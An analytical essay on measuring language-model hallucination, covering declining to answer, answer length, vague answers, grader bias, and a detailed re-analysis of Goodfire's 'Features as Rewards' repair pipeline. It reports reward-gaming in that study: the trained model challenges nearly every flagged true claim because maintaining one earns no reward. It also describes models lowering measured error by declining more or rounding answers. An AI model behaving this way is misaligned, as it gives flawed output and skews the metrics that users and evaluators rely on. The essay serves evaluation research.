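Developers usually place hidden instructions before the user's message, and changing these can change the hallucination rate. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested models on 50 questions, some of which the models should have declined for lack of evidence, and counted answering one of those as a hallucination. When the only change was an added instruction about when to decline, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a hallucination rate of 0%. But they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered, and the hallucination rate doesn't count those refusals.

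An instruction to be brief can lower the number of false claims per answer without making any claim more reliable. To separate the two effects, a tester needs the number of claims per answer as well as the error rate per claim. OpenAI published both for ordinary ChatGPT prompts, which makes the following calculation possible:

| | GPT-4o → gpt-5-main | o3 → gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 7.8 → 6.5 | 8.8 → 7.5 |
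| False claims per answer | 1.01 → 0.63 | 1.12 → 0.34 |
| False claims per answer if only length had changed | 1.01 → 0.84 | 1.12 → 0.96 |

Shorter answers alone would account for about 43% of gpt-5-main's reduction, but only 21% of gpt-5-thinking's. The rest came from a lower error rate per claim.

Longer answers can hide progress in the same way. GPT-5.5's share of responses with an error fell by only 3%, which OpenAI attributes to the model making more claims. Suppose the old model made 10 claims per response, each with a 10% chance of being false. If the new model's claims were false 23% less often, an increase to about 12.5 claims per response would be enough to limit the drop in the share of responses with an error to 3%.

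The error rate per claim doesn't account for vagueness. A model that believes the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1936 makes a false claim if it gives the year, but a true one if it writes "in the 1930s". Some scoring rules favor the vaguer answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis's knowledge test (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a grader marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct, which carries no penalty, while "28.0" counts as incorrect. A model that learned to round its doubtful answers could hallucinate less by this measure but be less useful to an engineer.

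A measure of usefulness can detect this, but it also has to account for answer length. HealthBench's rubrics give higher scores to long answers, so OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and Astra 56.9. Afterward, Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5 because its answers were about 550 characters shorter on average.

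The adjustment is reasonable for comparing quality, but if a developer reports false claims per answer next to an adjusted score, the new model benefits twice from being brief. OpenAI also publishes the unadjusted scores and average lengths, so readers can separate the effects. In a hallucination test, reporting the number of correct specific claims per answer would let readers do the same.

### Declining to answer

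A model can halve its errors by answering fewer questions. Suppose the old model in the table below takes a 100-question test. One possible successor declines a random half of the questions the old model attempted. Another declines mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

| | Old model | Declines at random | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 50, 40, 10 | 25, 20, 55 | 45, 20, 35 |
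| Wrong per question asked | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong per attempt | 44% | 44% | 31% |
| Wrong as a share of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 27% | 36% |
| Right minus wrong | +10 | +5 | +25 |
| Right minus three times wrong | −70 | −35 | −15 |

Both successors have halved their errors per question asked, but the model that declines at random hasn't improved per attempt. The fourth row uses Jackson and colleagues' definition of a hallucination rate (the example has no partially correct answers). The model that declines at random does best by this measure because it answers so few questions correctly, which makes the denominator larger.

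Their main score, the Omniscience Index, corresponds to the fifth row. It is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. On this score, the selective model does best and the random one worst. The index also has a weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth of the 36 models they tested.

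Their results show why one number isn't enough. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Both were wrong on roughly half of the questions they attempted, so Haiku's lower rate came from attempting fewer questions.

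The penalty for a wrong answer determines when a model should guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI researchers and a co-author propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t / (1 − t) points for a mistake, one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". A model with a probability q of being right then has an expected score of

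q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if q is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, as in the Omniscience Index, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) With no penalty, as on nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, a guess never scores worse than declining and may score better. Search doesn't remove this incentive, because the model still gains by guessing whenever it finds no clear answer.

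The paper stresses that the instructions must state the threshold. Jackson and colleagues instruct models to answer only if confident and to prefer declining to being wrong, but they don't state the penalty. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will decline many questions on which the index would reward an attempt. Part of the difference between two models' scores may therefore come from how they interpret "confident".

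A developer could fairly object that the selective model in the example has improved. It has no more knowledge than the old one, but it gives half as many wrong answers and only five fewer right ones. People who rely on its answers are better off, and if training produced the change, the change is part of the policy.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) supports this view. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave full marks for a correct answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. The trained model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It therefore answered about 18% of all the questions correctly, compared with about 10% if it had declined at random. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so the model mostly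 declined questions it would have got wrong.

A model can also become more cautious without getting better at telling what it knows. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reward for "I don't know" as a direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. A developer could raise this reward with each version and report a lower hallucination rate each time. A tester can check whether the model has become better at judging its own knowledge by comparing versions at the same share of questions attempted, or by stating several thresholds for answering and measuring errors at each.

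On AbstentionBench, which contains ill-posed and unanswerable questions, gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, and o3 declined 44%.

All of these scores require the grader to recognize a refusal. Hildebrand and colleagues used a program that gave each answer the label of the closest match among example statements and refusals. If the program labeled an answer a statement and the answer lacked any of the required phrases, it counted as a hallucination. A reviewer then checked 48 answers, 18 of them from the text-only pipeline. In two of those 18, the model had refused with a phrase like "the provided excerpt does not contain", and the program had counted the refusal as a hallucination.

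The reviewer's average agreement with the hallucination verdicts for that pipeline was 3.94 out of 5, compared with 4.89 and 4.75 for the other two groups. The misread refusals account for at most 8 of the 19 points by which the pipeline's ratings fell short of the maximum, but they show how the wording of refusals can affect a measured rate. Under this grader, training a model to decline more often in those words would not lower its rate, but a prompt that made it write "I cannot answer" instead would, even if it declined the same questions. Hildebrand and colleagues have since updated the program's examples, which could also lower the rate for the same answers.

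### The minimum comparison

To separate these effects, a report needs results for four sets of answers to the same prompts:

| | Without the pipeline | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | Old weights alone | Old weights with the new release's search, prompts and selection |
| New policy | New weights alone | The new release as users get it |

The first column compares the policies. Each row shows how much the pipeline adds to one set of weights, and this amount may differ between the two rows. The developer should choose one level of reasoning effort for all four sets before seeing the results. If the pipeline selects among several answers, the checker that selects them must not also grade the test.

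One grader should label all four sets without knowing which is which. Links and citations would reveal which answers came from a model with search, so the tester should remove them or have the grader check extracted claims one at a time. Humans should label a random sample from each set to check whether the grader's errors differ between sets. For each set, the tester should report the number of questions and the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers. For long answers, the tester should also report the number of claims and the share that are false.

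OpenAI tested o3 and gpt-5-thinking on LongFact and FActScore with search on and off, using o3 as the grader throughout. However, the published charts show only error rates, so readers can't tell how many claims each model made or whether one declined to answer more often.

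## A case in full: how much of a 58% reduction came from the trained model

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) includes nearly everything the four-way comparison requires. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of language models. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small open model from Google, and report that it became 58% less likely to hallucinate. That figure compares the original model on its own with the trained model inside a pipeline that detects suspect claims and inserts repairs while the model writes. Without the pipeline, the trained model makes 10% fewer false claims than the original. The other 48 points come partly from the pipeline and partly from skills the model learned in training but can use only inside the pipeline.

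The study counts hallucinations per answer. A hallucination is a claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with a web search tool, labels "not supported". Claims that it labels "insufficient information" don't count.

### From a suspect claim to an inserted repair

The test set contains 999 prompts from LongFact++ on biography, medicine, law and citations. The original model averages about 64 checkable claims per answer, and Gemini marks 17.5 of them as hallucinations.

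The pipeline relies on four probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). It works as follows:

1. One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends.
2. Another estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination, and flags it at 0.7 or above.
3. A separate prompt presents the flagged claim to the model as a student's possible mistake. The model decides whether to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short continuation to match.
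4. In the full version, the model writes 32 of these continuations. The most common decision wins, and a reward probe picks the best continuation of that type. There is one reward probe for corrections and one for retractions.
5. The pipeline inserts the correction or retraction right after the flagged claim, and the model carries on writing from there.

In one test answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from taking over Alstom's rail-signaling business in 2005. The Commission did block such a merger, but in 2019. The repair left the false sentence in the answer and inserted a retraction after it, in which the model wrote that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the reader should check the source.

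Gemini labeled about 5 million claims in the original model's answers and graded about 660,000 of its attempted repairs. The researchers trained the probes to predict these verdicts from the activations, mainly to save money. They estimate that scoring repairs during the first 300 steps of training would have cost at least $344,000 with Gemini, compared with about $3,800 with the probes.

Prasad and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make the model better at repairs. An illegible repair lost 0.2 points, while a vague repair or a decision to maintain the claim earned nothing. A specific correction earned between 0.1 and 0.95, depending on the probe's score, and a retraction earned at most about two thirds as much. The researchers rewarded retractions less because they are easier. Before training, 69% of the model's retractions succeeded, but only 15% of its corrections did.

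This scheme did not reward the model for making fewer false claims in the first place, so the 10% improvement in its unaided answers is a side effect of learning to repair them.

### Recomputing the published split

The paper divides the 58% into three parts. In the formulas below, the number of hallucinations per answer is G₀ from the original model, G₁ from the trained model on its own, and G₂ from the trained model when the pipeline inserts repairs. C is how many of the G₂ hallucinations the probes catch, and r is the share of those caught that the model successfully corrects or retracts. A is the number of true claims per answer that the probes flag (false alarms), and S is the share of those claims that the model maintains.

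policy reduction = 1 − G₁ / G₀

in-context reduction = (1 − G₂ / G₁) × (1 − policy reduction)

direct reduction = [C × r − A × (1 − S)] / G₁ × (1 − policy reduction)

(The paper prints the second formula without the first pair of brackets. Read literally, that version gives 45% instead of the reported 35%.)

Since 1 − policy reduction is the same as G₁ / G₀, each part is simply a number of hallucinations divided by the original 17.53. The averages over three seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers) in the paper's results table reproduce the published split:

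| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the original 17.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model on its own | 17.53 → 15.78 | 10.0% |
| Effect of inserted repairs on the rest of the text | 15.78 → 9.57 | 35.4% |
| Repairs themselves | 9.57 → 7.37 | 12.5% |
| Total | 17.53 → 7.37 | 58.0% |

For the last part, the probes catch 5.36 of the 9.57 hallucinations the model still writes, and the model repairs 3.10 of those. It also wrongly challenges 0.90 true claims per answer. The formula counts each of these as a new error, so the net gain is 2.20.

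The largest part of the reduction comes from hallucinations that the model doesn't write once its text contains repairs. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the study, suggests two reasons. Correcting an early mistake may prevent later claims based on it, and having repairs in the text may make the model more likely to write factual claims in general.

Results for the untrained model suggest that repairs don't have to be successful to have this effect. Only about 21% of its repairs to real hallucinations succeeded, yet inserting them cut the number of hallucinations it wrote by 26%. (Goodfire gives 24.9%, a point less than the results table implies.) An expression of doubt may therefore be enough to make the model more careful, whether or not it corrects the error. Replacing the repairs with a fixed phrase of doubt would test this.

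Inserted repairs can also derail an answer. In one answer, the model was explaining the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* when it inserted a retraction claiming it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it wrote. Prasad and colleagues found derailments like this in about 3% of answers, too few to explain a 35-point reduction.

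### Old and new weights, with and without the pipeline

The published split adds the trained weights first and the pipeline second. The paper also reports results for the original model inside the pipeline, so the two can also be added in the reverse order. The table below uses the versions in which the model writes one repair per flagged claim instead of 32, so that the pipeline is the same for both sets of weights. The numbers of hallucinations per answer, and the divisions of credit that follow, are calculated from the paper's results table. As in the published formula, each successful repair counts as removing an error, and each challenge to a true claim counts as adding one.

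| | Without the pipeline | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 17.53 | 12.04 (−31.3%) |
| Trained weights | 15.78 (−10.0%) | 7.61 (−56.6%) |

Choosing among 32 repairs therefore adds little, since it raises the total only from 56.6% to 58.0%.

If training and the pipeline worked independently, their combined reduction would be 41% by simple addition, or 38% if each removed a fixed proportion of the remaining errors. The measured reduction is 56.6%, about 15 points more than the sum. This extra reduction, called an interaction, appears only when training and the pipeline are combined.

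The interaction is unsurprising because the training taught the model to write repairs, and it writes them only when the pipeline flags a claim. Inside the pipeline, the share of caught hallucinations that it successfully repaired rose from about 21% to 56%, which accounts for about 6 of the 15 points. The other 9 come from the rest of the text, where inserted repairs prevented more hallucinations in the trained model than in the original.

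How much credit training gets depends on which change comes first in the calculation:

| Order of counting | Credit to training | Credit to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Training first, then the pipeline | 10.0 points | 46.6 points |
| The pipeline first, then training | 25.2 points | 31.3 points |
| Average of both orders | 17.6 points | 38.9 points |

The average is known as the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a fair way to divide a joint gain. It gives each contributor half of the interaction. This equal split is a convention, so the average is no closer to a true share than the figures in the other two rows.

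For practical decisions, one of the first two rows is usually more informative. Someone who downloads the trained weights and runs them without the probes gets the 10% reduction. For a developer who already runs the pipeline, training the model would reduce hallucinations from 12.04 to 7.61 per answer, or by 37%. Neither figure fully describes the policy, because the policy includes skill at repairing claims, which only shows when the pipeline prompts the model to repair them.

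The split between the repairs' direct effect and their effect on the rest of the text also depends on which is counted first. The researchers ran a version in which the trained model wrote repairs but the pipeline kept them out of the text. The total reduction was 31%, with 10 points from the policy and 21 from the repairs. When the pipeline inserts the repairs, the model writes fewer hallucinations for them to fix, so their direct contribution falls to 12 points. Inserting the repairs therefore accounts for 35 points of the reduction if it is counted before their direct effect and 25 points if counted after.

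The 10% policy gain is small but consistent, ranging from 9.4% to 10.4% across the three seeds. It grew during training, from zero at step 60 to about 6% at step 180 and 11% at step 300, then ended at 10% at step 360.

Prasad and colleagues also trained a version by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples instead of earning rewards. That version reached a 39.4% reduction with the pipeline and had essentially no policy gain. The 10% may therefore depend on reinforcement learning, although they ran the fine-tuned version with only one seed.

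Training can also target the answers directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports a 43.0% reduction in hallucination in long answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, using a reward based on checking the model's output against retrieved documents. The model and grader differed from those behind the 10% figure, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But the result is a reason not to treat 10% as a limit on how much training the policy can help.

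### Fewer claims, retracted claims and challenged truths

The trained model on its own made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it didn't improve by claiming less. With inserted repairs, the number fell to 59.1. Prasad and colleagues attribute the drop to greater caution, but the repairs also take up space in an answer of limited length.

The share of claims that were hallucinated fell from 27.6% for the original model to 24.9% for the trained model and 16.2% for the trained model with inserted repairs (before any credit for the repairs). The drop in the number of claims would have removed only 7% of the hallucinations if the error rate per claim had stayed the same. The policy and in-context reductions together came to 45%.

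The measured gain could also come from claims becoming harder to check. In the data collected for training, Gemini labeled 11.6% of the original model's claims "insufficient information", or about 7.5 per answer. The policy gain is only 1.75 hallucinations per answer, and it would be the same if the trained model had replaced that many refutable claims with obscure ones that Gemini couldn't verify. The results table has no column for "insufficient information" verdicts, so it can't rule this out.

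The total depends more on how retractions are counted. Of the hallucinations that the probes caught in the full version, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%. The formula gives a retraction as much credit as a correction. If only corrections counted, the repairs themselves would contribute 1.5 points instead of 12.5, and the overall reduction would be 47%.

There is a good argument for counting retractions as repairs, since a reader who sees a claim withdrawn is less likely to rely on it. But a retraction supplies no correct information, and it is easy to learn. After 60 steps of training, the model successfully handled 53% of caught hallucinations, almost all of them by retraction. By step 360 it corrected more errors (16.5%, up from 2.6%) and retracted fewer, but the share counted as repaired was 52%, so that measure does not show the improvement.

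Some repairs that Gemini graded as corrections also replace a false detail with something vaguer. For example, in one answer the model cited a 2010 study by "Weinberg et al." on cancer metabolism. The repair stated that no specific study of that kind existed and that the link was "generally understood through numerous studies". The new statement is true, but a user who wanted a citation still doesn't have one.

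The pipeline also damages some correct statements. When the probes flagged a true claim, the original model maintained it 38% of the time. The trained model almost never did, and in several runs it challenged every flagged true claim. This happened because maintaining a claim always earned zero reward, while any legible and specific challenge earned some. The reward probes also could not detect a mistaken challenge, since the researchers had trained them only on repairs to claims that Gemini had labeled false.

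Prasad and colleagues subtract this damage, which lowers their result by about 5 points. The loss is small because about 85% of the probes' flags are correct, so the model challenges only about one true claim per answer. Challenging flagged claims would do more harm with a lower flagging threshold, or on a subject where the probes are less accurate.

The researchers also checked whether the training had made the model worse in other ways. On ten standard benchmarks, most scores changed by a point or less, and the largest change was a two-point drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then asked Gemini to choose between answers from the original and trained models on completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy. It chose the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 pairs, effectively a tie. This is evidence against a large loss of detail in the unaided answers, but it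 doesn't show whether readers would accept the full system's answers, which the pipeline interrupts about six times each with phrases like "actually, let me check that".

### One grader from the training labels to the final score

Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the data for the probes, the probes supplied the rewards, and Gemini then graded the results with the same prompts and search tool it had used for labeling. A consistent mistake by Gemini could therefore raise the final score. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most of their labels are "internally consistent by construction".

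To check for errors, they reviewed more than 500 randomly sampled examples by hand, repeating the web searches and judging both the label and the boundaries of each claim. That is ten times the number of details in the human check of the original LongFact++ labels. But the audit appendix doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with Gemini or separate the original model's answers from the trained model's. The reviewers checked both claim labels and repair grades throughout the project, so the audit served more to find faults in the pipeline than as a final test of the grader.

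Without those figures, a small differential error could account for the whole policy gain. Suppose both models hallucinate in 25% of their claims, and Gemini grades the original model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. These error rates are invented, but they give a measured rate of 27.5%, almost exactly what the study found. The trained model's measured rate was 24.9%. Any of the following changes would produce a rate close to that, with no real improvement:

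| Gemini's errors on the trained model's answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses more hallucinations | 0.70 | 0.90 | 25.0% |
| It flags fewer true claims | 0.80 | 0.935 | 24.9% |
| Both, to a smaller degree | 0.75 | 0.92 | 24.8% |

An audit of 500 claims would probably not detect the change in the second row. With 250 claims from each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference in specificity would be about 5.5 points, which is larger than the 3.5-point change.

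False flags could also make the policy's real gain look smaller than it is. If Gemini had the same sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 for both models, the true reduction from the policy would be about 15%.

Several features of the study make a spurious policy gain less likely. Most importantly, the rewards applied to the repairs, not the answers around them. Training put direct pressure on the model to write repairs that Gemini would accept, but only indirect pressure on its ordinary claims. The 12.5 points credited to the repairs are therefore more likely to be spurious than the 10 points credited to the policy.

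The researchers also ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. If they had run them on the model in training, it could have learned to change its activations so that the probes scored bad repairs highly. With a frozen copy, the model can raise its reward only by changing its text. After training, the reward probes picked out good repairs equally well from the trained model's activations and from the original's, so training doesn't seem to have corrupted the signal. Using a frozen copy doesn't protect against mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini.

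Prasad and colleagues also measured how much the training changed the model's predictions for each word. The change was larger within false claims than within true ones, by 24% to 31% according to the appendix (the main text gives 10% to 20%). They take this as evidence that training mainly affected the hallucinations. But a model is usually less certain of its next word when it hallucinates, so almost any training might shift those predictions more.

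The effect of inserting repairs is much harder to attribute to grader error. With the trained model and inserted repairs, the measured rate was 16.2% of claims. If the true rate were still 25%, Gemini's sensitivity would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.35. If sensitivity stayed at 0.80, even perfect specificity would lower the measured rate only to 20%. The grading could still be biased, because the inserted repairs show which answers came from the pipeline, and Gemini may grade a claim differently when the surrounding text contains many corrections.

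The revised paper still relies on Gemini for its results, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a regrading by humans or another company's model. Goodfire has put graded answers online, so an outside group could regrade them without repeating the training. To confirm the effect of the inserted repairs with human labels alone, the group would need about 200 claims from the original model and 200 from the full system for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 27.6% and 16.2%. The same chance of detecting the policy gain, from 27.6% to 24.9%, would require about 4,200 claims from each model, and more if errors cluster within answers.
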